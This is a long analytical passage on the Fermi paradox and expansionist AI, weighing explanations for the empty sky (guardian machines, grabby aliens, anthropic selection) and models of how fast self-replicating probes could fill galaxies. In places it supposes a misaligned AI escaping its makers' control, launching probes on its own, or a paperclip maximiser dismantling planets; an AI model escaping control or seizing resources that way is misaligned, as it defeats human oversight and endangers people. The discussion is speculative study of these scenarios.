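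An AI might succeed where a club of civilisations would fail, because nobody would have to persuade thousands of species to agree. Sandberg and colleagues imagine that a sleeping civilisation leaves machines behind to guard its territory, having settled its policy before the first ones left home. These guardians would let young civilisations live but forbid anything that used up the owner's resources, such as launching self-replicating probes to settle the galaxy. They could last almost indefinitely by keeping spare copies and slowly adding more. This part of the proposal can hold despite the failure of its thermodynamic argument, since an AI might have other reasons to guard a galaxy.

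If such a machine exists, we should see nothing unusual until someone on Earth tries to launch a self-replicating probe, and then the attempt should fail. Crawford suggests a test we could do sooner. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, including specks of unusual alloy about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which are fine enough for starlight to push them out between the stars. A quarantine that kept out every spaceship could still let these specks drift in, and some might now lie in the Moon's soil. A galaxy rich in complex life but with no technology anywhere would also hint at such a machine, although we would see the same thing if complex life rarely developed technology.

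The main objection is that such a guardian needs unusual goals. It has to want to patrol the galaxy for billions of years without using it, and to tolerate young species even though preventing them from arising would be easier.

If the policing hypothesis is true, at least one AI or its owner has done what instrumental convergence predicts, spreading across the galaxy and keeping control of it. We could then infer nothing from the silence about how often AI escapes its makers, only that the first machine to spread has tolerated us so far. The hypothesis also offers little reassurance about AI on Earth, because guards who cared only about the rest of the galaxy might confine a rogue AI to the Solar System without protecting us from it.

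### The price of predicting exactly what we see

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* objects that people take explanations of this kind seriously because they would explain the silence, not because anything else makes them likely. These explanations also have to work almost without exception, as Hart insisted.

If few of the ways machines could have spread would have kept them hidden, our failure to see them makes it less likely that they have spread. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that machines have spread through the galaxy and that none have. Suppose also that only one in a hundred of the ways they could have spread would leave the Earth intact, the stars uncovered and the radio quiet. Observing all three then favours "none have" by a hundred to one, and the chance that machines have spread drops from 50 per cent to about one per cent.

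Narrowing the hypothesis to "machines have spread and are hidden" doesn't improve its odds. The narrower hypothesis predicts the silence perfectly, but it covers only a hundredth of the original possibilities. Its probability before the observation was therefore half of one per cent, against 50 per cent for a galaxy without machines. The odds against it are still a hundred to one, because the lower starting probability cancels the gain from fitting the evidence better.

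The idea that expanding machines are hidden quickly becomes less probable if several unrelated machines have spread, because every one of them has to stay hidden. Policing avoids this problem because the first machine decides what the others may do. For anyone who thinks civilisations are common, policing is therefore the best explanation of how the machines stay hidden, though the strange goals it requires of the first machine still make it less probable.

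A hypothesis can escape the penalty if there is an independent reason to expect machines to behave as it describes. Aestivation seemed to have one, because Sandberg and colleagues arrived at it by asking what would be best for a civilisation in the very long run. If their physics had held up, we should have expected ambitious machines to stay silent. Since it did not, waiting is only one of many odd choices that machines might make.

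A paperclip maximiser is among the machines least likely to leave usable stars untouched. It gains nothing by stopping at a few archives or, by Bennett and colleagues' argument, by waiting while the stars burn down. It might hide while it was small and had stronger neighbours, but staying hidden would mean giving up nearly all the paperclips it could ever make. It would also have no reason to preserve the Earth as a zoo, since it could make paperclips from the planet's roughly two trillion trillion kilograms of iron. If one expanding machine in a hundred would escape our notice but only one paperclip maximiser in a million would, the same even odds would fall to about one per cent for expanding machines in general and to one in a million for paperclip maximisers.

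## The reply that we could only exist where the machines had not arrived

Machines might go unseen even without trying to hide, because they would take apart the planets from which anyone could have seen them. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out in 2012 that life only gets as far as asking about aliens on worlds that nobody has taken apart for resources, so everyone who asks why no machine has arrived must live where none has. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions observers need in order to exist limit what they can observe.

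Anyone who asks how common expansionist AI is will certainly find their home planet intact, whether it is common or rare. The likelihood ratio is 1, so Earth's survival seems to be no evidence either way. The commenter added that we would see nothing even if every civilisation kept control of its AI and expanded successfully, because we could only exist in the last part of the universe that nobody had reached.

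The argument so far explains why no machine has come here, but not why we see none elsewhere. We might still see machines that were on their way, depending on how fast they travel.

### How much warning a fast front gives

Suppose an expander spreads in every direction at a steady speed *v*, in space that is not itself expanding. After a time *t*, its light has filled a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light, and its machines have filled a smaller sphere of radius *vt*. People living between the two surfaces can see the machines coming. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the larger sphere that the machines have not yet overrun is

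1 − (*v*/*c*)<sup>3</sup>

The last column of the table gives the chance that a planet the machines have not yet reached sees no expanders, assuming that a typical planet should by now have received light from ten on average.

| Speed of the front | Share not yet overrun | Warning at 100,000 light years | Chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 99.9% | 900,000 years | 0.005% |
| 0.5*c* | 87.5% | 100,000 years | 0.02% |
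| 0.9*c* | 27% | 11,000 years | 7% |
| 0.99*c* | 3% | 1,000 years | 74% |
| 0.999*c* | 0.3% | 100 years | 97% |

If ten expanders are expected, the reply works only if they spread faster than about 97 per cent of the speed of light, the speed at which a surviving planet would see one expander on average. If a thousand are expected, they would have to spread faster than 99.97 per cent of the speed of light. If only one is expected, an empty sky is unsurprising at any speed, but expanders are then already rare, which leaves little for the reply to explain.

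It is unclear whether machines could spread this fast. The commenter who proposed 99.9 per cent of the speed of light noted that particle accelerators already push particles faster than that, but nobody in the discussion had a convincing way to slow a probe down when it arrived. Another participant expected the thin matter between galaxies to pulverise the probe. Stopping to build and launch new probes would also slow the spread. If the machines advanced in hops of ten light years, averaging 99 per cent of the speed of light would leave at most 37 days for this work at each stop, even if the probes flew at almost the speed of light. Sending probes straight to distant galaxies would avoid most of these stops.

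Within a single galaxy, speed matters much less. As Hart argued, even slow ships would cross the Milky Way in a tiny fraction of its age, so any expander that set out in our galaxy would almost certainly have reached us by now. The reply therefore works even for slow machines when it explains why we see none approaching from nearby stars, and requires very fast machines only to explain why we see none in distant galaxies.

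### Why we should be living earlier

Another participant in the 2012 discussion thought that fast expansion did not explain why we see an empty sky. If civilisations were common and expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would have filled most of the universe early on. Few new civilisations could then have arisen as late as ours, and nearly all those that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier.

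A rough calculation shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose expanders appear at a steady rate and spread at almost the speed of light. The expected number that have reached a given planet then grows with the fourth power of the universe's age, because they have had more time to appear and more space to come from. If that number is ten today, a planet has about one chance in 22,000 of having been reached by none. When the universe was half its present age, the number was about 0.6, and a planet had a better than even chance of this. If new civilisations were equally common at both times, about 12,000 times as many would have seen no expanders at the earlier time.

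The first commenter admitted that this was worrying, but still held that a young civilisation living when we do should expect an empty sky. That is correct if the machines are fast enough, but it takes for granted when we live, which is the evidence against the reply.

The calculation also assumes that civilisations arise at a steady rate. If they arise much more often as the universe ages, hardly any existed early on, and we may have appeared at a typical time.

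### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how common expanders are from when humans appeared and the fact that we see no aliens in the sky. In its model, "grabby" civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only when they meet one another. No new grabby civilisation can start inside a region that another one holds. Like any expander, a grabby civilisation need not have living members.

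One of the model's three parameters is the power *n*, which describes how steeply the chance of an expander appearing rises with time. If no others interfere, the chance that one has appeared in a given region by time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from the number of hard steps, which is about 4 judging by the time the Earth has left and about 12 judging by the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. They use 6 as their middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

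Another parameter sets the timescale, and so determines how common expanders are at any date. To fit it, Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of producing an expander within about ten million years. They can then treat our date as a random draw from the dates at which expanders set out, even if our descendants choose to stay at home. They compare this to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump, without having to jump.

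The last parameter is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from the fact that we see no expanders in the sky. According to their model, expanders already control a third to a half of the universe by the time a typical new one sets out. If expanders were slow, we should see their enormous territories. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, examined 27 scenarios and found that the nearest territory would usually cover about one per cent of the sky, to within a factor of ten. That is some 2,000 times the area of the full Moon. In one of Hanson and colleagues' simulations, with *n* at 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, more than three quarters of new expanders could already see another. They conclude that expanders, if they exist, probably travel at more than half the speed of light.

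The model's main attraction is that it explains why humans appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times longer. If intelligent life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has about a million times the chance of producing it. If planets around long-lived stars are suitable, most civilisations should arise in the very distant future. For planets that can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, the calculations usually place humanity among the earliest one per cent of civilisations. In the model, expanders will soon have taken the planets on which later civilisations would have evolved, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky has to come early.

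Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanders now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They expect each to eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. If these estimates are right, expanders could be common in the universe even though none has reached our galaxy.

The model does not determine how often a civilisation like ours produces an expander. Almost every civilisation might produce one, which would make civilisations nearly as rare as expanders, or many thousands might stay quiet for each one that expands. On the middle estimate, we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every expander. The model therefore fits both a high and a low chance that humanity will build an expansionist AI. The astronomer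 Avi Loeb inferred from it that our chance of producing an expander was below one in 10,000. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replies that if nobody else has ever lived in the Milky Way, the ratio of quiet civilisations to expanders could be at most 10,000, so our chance might be high.

### Criticisms of the model

Critics have disputed the hard steps and also questioned whether humans are early at all. According to Hanson's post, Kipping thinks it simpler to suppose that planets around small, long-lived stars cannot produce creatures like us. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had inferred something similar from the fact that we do not live near such a star. Hanson answers that these planets seem unsuitable mainly because they differ from the Earth. He adds that life may develop in other ways, for instance on ocean-covered planets, which he says are common and avoid most of the problems.

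The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* found that the answer depends heavily on this point. Its attempt to reproduce the model's result using the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which treats us as a random draw from the observers in some group, instead gave a probability of about 85 per cent that there are no expanders in the part of the universe we could ever affect. The conclusion reversed when planets around long-lived stars were assumed to be certainly suitable for advanced life. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), it was almost certain that there are many expanders. The model's estimates are therefore much less secure than the simple formula suggests.

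Kipping also objects that no experiment could disprove the claim that expanders travel at nearly the speed of light. Hanson replies that we can at least learn how fast our own machines could go, and that he infers the high speed from the empty sky rather than assuming it. But the inference works only if expanders exist. The sky would look the same if there were none, so its emptiness cannot show that anything is spreading that fast. Kipping prefers to suppose that expansion almost never happens. Hanson finds this hard to believe, since intelligent life would be common if there were no hard steps.

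Ivliev questions the assumption that expanders are easy to see. If they spread quietly, the date of our arrival still limits how common they can be, but the empty sky is no longer evidence that they spread fast. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest looking for faint circular borders in the sky where an expander's territory ends.

Lorec, in *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, also objects that the deadline does not explain why we find ourselves so early if later civilisations have huge populations of conscious beings. Most observers would then live inside an expander's territory, so it would be surprising that we do not. The objection is weaker if the expanders are machines without consciousness, because there might then be no later observers we could have been.

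### When a selection effect cancels evidence

The reply rests on the idea that an observation is not evidence if we could not have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad is a well-known counterexample. Fifty expert marksmen fire at you and all miss. You could not have observed anything else, since you would otherwise be dead, but you should still want to know why you are alive. If each marksman misses by accident one time in ten, all fifty will do so only once in 10<sup>50</sup> times. Your survival is therefore overwhelming evidence that they meant to miss.

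Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that survivors can underestimate a danger because they survived it. Suppose that in any million years there is a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. The chance of no eruption is then 50 per cent, the chance of an eruption that humanity survives is 5 per cent, and the chance of extinction is 45 per cent. Humanity survives in 55 per cent of cases, and only one in 11 of those cases includes an eruption, so survivors judging by their own past would think eruptions 5.5 times rarer than they are.

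The deadlier a type of disaster is, the more survivors will underestimate how often it happens. If it always kills everyone, no one alive will find a trace of it in their own past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no reliable estimate of such risks. Their main example was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. They rejected the argument that particle colliders must be safe because the Earth has survived more violent natural collisions for billions of years. An expander that spread at nearly the speed of light and dismantled every planet it reached would be a similar disaster, so their reasoning would support the reply.

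Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow creates no bias. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors should expect to find if they already know how often eruptions occur. But survivors who are trying to estimate that frequency must also consider how long they have survived. With the same odds, humanity would have only about one chance in 10<sup>26</sup> of lasting through a hundred periods of a million years, so surviving that long is strong evidence that eruptions are less frequent. Thomas shows that this cancels the distortion, which makes the recorded frequency a good guide.

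Thomas argues that it makes no difference whether we could have observed a fatal eruption. He imagines Jill, a Martian whose life does not depend on what happens on Earth. Jill learns that a great many generations have lived on Earth without a fatal eruption, and reasonably concludes that such eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, has the same information, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and that difference is not evidence about volcanoes. Jack should therefore reach the same conclusion, even though he could never have found a fatal eruption in his own past.

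Selection sometimes does remove the evidence. In one of Thomas's examples, David looks for ten people who have reached the age of 100 on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this isn't evidence about the diet, because David would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

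If David searches for centenarians, he is likely to find a group of them whether or not the diet is healthy, but if he picks people when they are young, he is much more likely to end up with a group of centenarians if the diet is healthy. A selection effect cancels the evidence only when the fact that guaranteed the observation was equally likely under both hypotheses.

### Nothing arrived and nothing seen

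If expanders had reached the Earth, we would not be here to ask why none have. But the Earth was less likely to last four and a half billion years if expanders are common than if they are rare. By Thomas's reasoning, its survival is therefore evidence against common expanders, just as surviving the firing squad is evidence that the fifty shooters weren't all trying to kill you.

A defender of the reply can answer that we are more like the centenarians David searched for, because nobody chose the Earth in advance. In a large enough universe, some planets will escape however common the machines are, and people on those planets will ask why they were spared. Whether this answer succeeds depends on how we should reason from our own existence, and Thomas acknowledges that his analysis relies on a disputed choice about this.

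The date at which we live offers some evidence even to people who accept the shadow. Thomas describes how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow when estimating the risk of events like vacuum decay. If such events were frequent, observers would probably live on planets that formed early, before one occurred. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom inferred with 95 per cent confidence that these events happen, on average, less than once every 2.5 billion years. When Thomas counts our survival itself as evidence, the limit becomes once every 4.5 billion years. The model assumes a constant risk, and the risk from expanders would change over time, but the same reasoning applies. It closely resembles the objection from the 2012 discussion. Even without treating our survival as evidence, we should be surprised to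 live so late if fast expanders had been common for long.

Selection does not guarantee an empty sky, because we could easily have lived on a planet with an expander in view. If expanders usually travel at half the speed of light or less, the empty sky is strong evidence that few are within view. If they travel at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, it is hardly evidence at all, because almost nobody would see them before they arrived.

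Together, the two observations are equally strong evidence against common expanders, whatever their speed. Suppose again that we should expect light from ten expanders to have reached us. If they expand at half the speed of light, a planet has a 29 per cent chance of escaping them, and a planet that escapes has a 0.02 per cent chance of seeing none. At 99 per cent of light speed, the chance of escaping is only 0.006 per cent, but a planet that escapes has a 74 per cent chance of seeing none. At either speed, the chance that none has arrived and none is visible is about one in 22,000.

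For someone who agrees with Thomas, then, faster machines do not make the silence easier to explain. They make it easier to explain only for someone who disregards the Earth's survival and also takes its late date for granted. For that person, very fast expanders bring the likelihood ratio close to 1, so the estimate of how common expansionist AI is barely changes.

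## How far a few expanding civilisations would have spread by now

The absence of any sign of aliens is stronger evidence against expansionist AI if each expanding civilisation would have covered a lot of space by now. Thousands could exist without any having reached us if they never left their own regions of the galaxy. But if they can cross between galaxies, even one that set out hundreds of millions of light years away could be here already.

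### Crossing one galaxy

Hart's ships would have crossed the Milky Way in about two million years, and Tipler's probes in under 300 million. Both figures assume that travellers move on soon after they arrive. Eric Jones simulated settlers who left only when their planet had filled up. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Jones's settlers advanced at about 6 per cent of the speed of their ships. With ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, they would still cross the galaxy in about 17 million years.

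Newman and Sagan got a much slower result in 1981. They argued that a civilisation can last a long time only if its population hardly grows, and that such a civilisation would seldom send anyone out. Filling the galaxy could then take longer than the galaxy has existed. They also expected civilisations to stop settling new worlds eventually, and calculated that if the settling phase lasts less than three million years, we should not expect anyone to have settled the Earth. Both assumptions are doubtful. Sending a few people to another star does little to relieve crowding at home, so population growth is a poor guide to whether anyone would go. And every settlement would have to lose interest permanently; assuming that they all would is the monocultural fallacy again.

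In the 1990s Geoffrey Landis proposed that settlement might stop by chance. In his model, each new colony either founds colonies of its own, with probability *P*, or never does. Mathematicians call this a percolation problem. The outcome depends on whether *P* is above a critical value, which would be about 0.31 if the stars formed a cubic grid in which each had six neighbours. Below the critical value, settlement always ends after a finite number of colonies. Well above it, settlers fill everything except small pockets surrounded by colonies that have stopped expanding. Near it, both the filled and the empty regions can be very large, and the Earth might lie in an empty one.

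Later simulations differ on whether such voids would last. *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (2018) describes a slow process that leaves large voids, so a civilisation could span the galaxy without having come here. Hair and Hedman, however, found that most large voids eventually filled in. The models quoted in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) covered 250,000 years, and the largest remaining void was about 30 light years across, which is less than the distance our own radio signals have already travelled.

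Most of these models treat the stars as fixed. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues let them move at about 30 kilometres a second, as stars near the Sun do. Settled stars then drift into unsettled regions. The fastest stars, at around 100 kilometres a second, would carry settlements across the galaxy in about 300 million years, no matter how slow the ships were or how short their range was.

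Filling the galaxy takes longer than crossing it, but not much longer. One settled system becomes a hundred billion after about 36 doublings, so ten billion years is enough unless each doubling takes more than 270 million years. Expansion would be that slow only if settlers waited for a usable star to pass within about 4,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun before travelling to it.

### What stops settlers but not machines

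Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues nevertheless found ways in which a settled galaxy might leave the Earth alone. Suitable worlds may be scarce, which they call the Aurora effect after a novel about a planet that seems habitable but that nobody can settle. Settlements may also die out. Once settlers have spread everywhere they can, the share of suitable systems occupied at any time is roughly

share occupied = 1 − (time between new settlements ÷ lifetime of a settlement)

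If each settlement founds another every half a million years and lasts a million, half of the suitable systems are occupied. If only 3 per cent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the Earth has had no visitors in the past million years. In one simulation, settlements survived only in a few clusters that kept resettling themselves, and the chance of no visitors was about 89 per cent.

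The absence of settlers may need explaining only for the last million years, because the traces of older ones could have worn away. If someone lived here for 10,000 years four billion years ago, the rocks would almost certainly not show it. But a machine that dismantles planets would have destroyed the Earth, so such machines must have stayed away for the Earth's whole history, about 4,500 million years. If the Earth had an independent 89 per cent chance of escaping them in each million years, its chance of escaping them for that whole time would be about one in 10<sup>228</sup>.

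A shortage of suitable worlds should also matter less to machines, as Kipping points out. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' model implies that if stars stood still and ships could fly ten light years, settlers would stall unless about 38 per cent of nearby systems suited them. Machines that could use any system would need a range of only about seven light years to keep spreading. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* notes that probes can also carry on after the society that built them has died. And if all the copies run the same program, they are unlikely to stop expanding at random, as colonies do in Landis's model.

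Sagan and Newman also argued, against Tipler, that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a faulty copy might ignore the limits on its reproduction and turn the whole galaxy into more probes. Keith Wiley, who wrote the paper on transportation bandwidth, replies that filling the galaxy takes only about 100 billion copies. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. Wiley expects carefully engineered probes to be even more reliable.

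Caution can keep a civilisation from launching probes only while it controls its AI. A misaligned AI that escaped control could launch them itself. Sagan and Newman's answer therefore requires civilisations to be almost as careful with AI as with probes.

Wiley also estimates how many probes should be in the Solar System by now. Wiley assumes that the galaxy has had between 100,000 and ten billion settled societies, that at least a tenth of them launched probes, and that each mission reached at least one per cent of the stars. The result is between a hundred and a hundred billion probes. Anyone who thinks civilisations are rare will reject the assumed number of societies, so the estimate mainly shows that it is hard to believe in both many civilisations and ordinary probes.

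### Reaching other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilisation that can travel between stars can also travel between galaxies, because the main difference is that the journey takes longer. They calculate what it would take to send a probe to every reachable galaxy.

Each probe carries a replicator, the part that lands on a planet or asteroid and starts building. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator weighs 30 grams. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram but grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes is taken from a cautious design that Freitas published in 1980, which would take 500 years to copy itself.

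The launcher can stay at home, but the probe has to carry whatever it needs to slow down. If it uses a rocket, its mass at launch, *m*<sub>0</sub>, depends on the replicator's mass, *m*<sub>1</sub>, and the speed *v* it has to lose:

*v* = *c* tanh[(*w*/*c*) ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *w* is the effective speed of the exhaust. Armstrong and Sandberg put it at about 4 per cent of the speed of light for nuclear fission, 8 per cent for fusion and 57 per cent for antimatter. A higher exhaust speed lets the probe travel faster, and a faster probe can reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

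| Rocket for slowing down | Speed of the probe | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Probes for each galaxy | Time to launch them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The launch times are based on the assumption that a swarm of solar collectors catches all the Sun's light and turns a third of it into usable energy. Machines would build the swarm from the planet Mercury. Each batch of collectors would power the mining of material for the next, so the work would speed up, and Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years. With the 500-tonne replicator, launching everything would take between about 900 and 11,400 years instead of hours.

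The Sun's output over six hours is more than ten billion years' worth of humanity's present energy use. An expander could begin with far less, because launching one fusion probe would take about as much energy as humanity uses in three years. Each probe that arrived could fill its galaxy in the same way, so two or three generations of copies could reach every available star. So few generations would leave little opportunity for copying errors or changing goals to stop the expansion.

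Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated how many galaxies could have sent a probe that would be here by now. At half the speed of light, about 2.6 million galaxies are close enough if the probes left two billion years ago, and 77 million if they left five billion years ago. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the numbers are 17 million and 388 million.

### Dust, durability and copying

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies the weakest parts of their design. Under the rocket equation, if the fission rocket turned half as much of its fuel into energy, the probe's launch mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to more than 9,000.

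Dust matters because, at these speeds, hitting a tiny grain is like being hit by a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

*R* = exp(*dAρ*)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the longest journeys at 99 per cent of the speed of light, *R* is about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. Ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. Slower probes have more to spare, since small grains do them less harm. They need fewer than two probes per galaxy, and ten times the dust would raise that to about a thousand at most.

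All these figures assume that the probe can fold itself up to a cross-section of one square centimetre. That is hard to believe for the heavier probes, since a 35-tonne rod of solid uranium that thin would be 18 kilometres long. A realistic probe would need a shield, such as a light screen flying ahead of it, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of their calculation.

The probes also have to last. At half the speed of light, a trip of ten light years takes 20 years, and a trip of ten million light years takes 20 million years. No spacecraft has worked for even a century. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a probe able to lie dormant between stars could probably do so between galaxies. But on the longer trip, cosmic rays and slow chemical changes would have a million times as long to damage it.

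No one has built a machine that can fully copy itself from raw rock, either. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects humanity to manage this fairly soon, perhaps before it has engines for interstellar flight. Living things prove that self-replication is possible, but a bacterium finds many of its ingredients ready-made. A probe would have to refine its own metals and make its own computer chips. Ellery thinks its makers would need to give it a capable AI and restrict that AI's broader abilities. If so, civilisations would face at least part of the problem of controlling AI before they could send out probes.

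None of these objections shows that intergalactic travel is impossible, and slower probes avoid some of them. A good way to test the argument is therefore to assume that expanders travel at only a tenth of the speed of light.

### How few expanders would fill the universe

Kipping's 2026 model calculates how common expanders would have to be to take over most of the universe. It treats their spread like an epidemic, in which a galaxy becomes "infected" when an expander arises there or arrives from elsewhere, and stays infected permanently. The result depends on how often expanders arise, how fast they spread and when the first ones could have started.

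Let *X* be the number of expanders that we should expect to have reached a typical galaxy by now. If they arise independently, the chance that none has reached it is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>, so the infected fraction of all galaxies is

*f* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>

To estimate *X*, suppose for now that the universe is not expanding. An expander that started a time *s* ago, moving at speed *u*, has spread a distance *us*. It has therefore reached our galaxy if it started anywhere within a sphere of that radius around us, which has a volume of (4π/3)(*us*)<sup>3</sup>. If there are *n* galaxies per unit of volume, and each produces expanders at a rate *λ*, then new expanders appear in the sphere at a rate of *nλ* times its volume. Adding up every possible starting time, from now back to a time *T* ago, gives

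*X* ≈ (π/3)*nλu*<sup>3</sup>*T*<sup>4</sup>

Our galaxy might also produce an expander of its own, but that adds only *λT*, which is too small to matter here.

Kipping assumes 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). At a tenth of the speed of light, an expander covers about 31 megaparsecs in a billion years. If the first expanders set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, as long as the Earth took to produce us, then *T* is 9.3 billion years. Half of all galaxies are infected when *X* is about 0.69, which requires a *λ* of about 3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> expanders per galaxy per billion years.

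The full model includes the expansion of the universe and needs only about a third of that rate, 1.1 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Galaxies used to be closer together, so early expanders could reach more of them in the same time. Over 9.3 billion years, this rate amounts to one expander per million galaxies.

| First expanders set out | Speed | Expanders needed to infect half of all galaxies |
|---|---|---|
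| 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang | 0.1*c* | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | 0.1*c* | 1 per million galaxies |
| 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | almost *c* | 1 per billion galaxies |

The later start allows for the time rocky planets took to form. The star Kepler-444 has five small planets that formed when the universe was less than three billion years old, and Kipping adds the 4.5 billion years that intelligence took to evolve on Earth. Kipping thinks this start date is too cautious because it assumes that no rocky planets are older and that intelligence has never evolved faster than it did here.

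The universe changes from nearly empty to nearly full over a narrow range. At a tenth of the speed of light, with the earlier start, the infected fraction rises as follows.

| Expanders that have ever arisen | Galaxies infected by now |
|---|---|
| 1 per 100 million galaxies | 0.7% |
| 1 per 10 million | 7% |
| 1 per million | 50% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 per 10,000 | all but one in 10<sup>30</sup> |

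With about 100 billion stars in a typical galaxy, one expander for every 10<sup>16</sup> stars would have left hardly any galaxy untouched.

### Where expanders should be visible

Kipping's model is a simplified version of one in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015), which compares expanding civilisations to the bubbles in a liquid that has started to boil. Olson's model has one front for the arrival of the probes and another for when their use of a galaxy becomes visible from far away. A longer delay between the two gives distant observers less warning. If the probes are fast and the delay is long enough, nobody can see the expansion before it reaches them.

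Olson mentions an AI accident as one possible cause of expansion, in which a machine keeps spreading beyond its galaxy because a crude goal such as "maximize performance" gives it no reason to stop there. Olson (2017) adds in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that such accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe, even if most advanced species had given up all worldly ambition.

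*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2018) examines how far away we should expect to see an expanding civilisation. It works through 81 scenarios with different expansion speeds, histories of habitability and assumptions about whether humans appeared at an average date or late (one standard deviation after the average). As in the grabby aliens model, the date when humans appeared limits how common expanding civilisations can be. The results below are for scenarios in which bursts of radiation from exploding stars sometimes set life back.

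| Speed | Expanders in view, if our date is average | Distance at which we should expect to see one | Expanders in view, if we are late | Distance at which we should expect to see one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 57 | 770 million light years | 520 | 210 million light years |
| 0.3*c* | 2.1 | 3.4 billion | 19 | 820 million |
| 0.5*c* | 0.4 | none expected | 3.7 | 2 billion |
| 0.7*c* | 0.1 | none expected | 1 | 7.3 billion |
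| 0.9*c* | 0.02 | none expected | 0.2 | none expected |

In nearly all the scenarios, the nearest visible expander is more than about 250 million light years away. So we should expect to find none in nearby galaxies, even if expanders are taking over the universe. In the exceptions, expansion is slow and humans appear improbably late.

This conclusion depends on what Olson calls the expansion hypothesis, that a civilisation that fills its own galaxy will probably go on to others. It would already have the technology and have shown that it wants distant resources. The results hold if about one in ten such civilisations continues, but would need revising if only one in a thousand did. In that case, nearby galaxies might contain civilisations that had filled them and stopped.

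Olson's and Kipping's estimates roughly agree. Olson's more realistic scenarios imply about one new expanding civilisation per 5 to 15 million galaxies every billion years, using Kipping's density of galaxies and assuming expansion at a tenth of the speed of light and that humans appeared at an average date. Kipping's model requires one per nine million for half the universe to be filled. Both models use the same geometry, so the agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic.

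### How much the assumptions matter

*X* depends on the cube of the expansion speed, so at half the speed, expanders would have to be eight times as common to fill the same share of the universe. Both models also assume that the speed stays constant relative to nearby galaxies, but a coasting probe would slow down relative to them as the universe expands. If it set out at a tenth of the speed of light when the universe was half its present size, it would now be passing galaxies at only a twentieth. To maintain their speed, expanders would have to stop and relaunch, or speed up along the way.

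Pausing at each galaxy need not slow the expansion much. Kipping puts galaxies typically about 15 million light years apart, a journey of 150 million years at a tenth of the speed of light. Olson allows ten million years to colonise a galaxy, and a pause that long at each stop would slow the expansion by only about 6 per cent. A pause of a billion years would slow it by 87 per cent, and filling half the universe would then take about one expander per 2,000 galaxies. Near the speed of light, even the ten-million-year pause would slow the expansion by 40 per cent, raising the threshold from one expander per billion galaxies to about one per 200 million.

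Galaxies are clumped together rather than evenly distributed. Olson tested whether this matters on a map of more than 40,000 galaxies, with expanders that branched from one galaxy to the next, and found that a smoothly growing sphere was still a good approximation of their spread.

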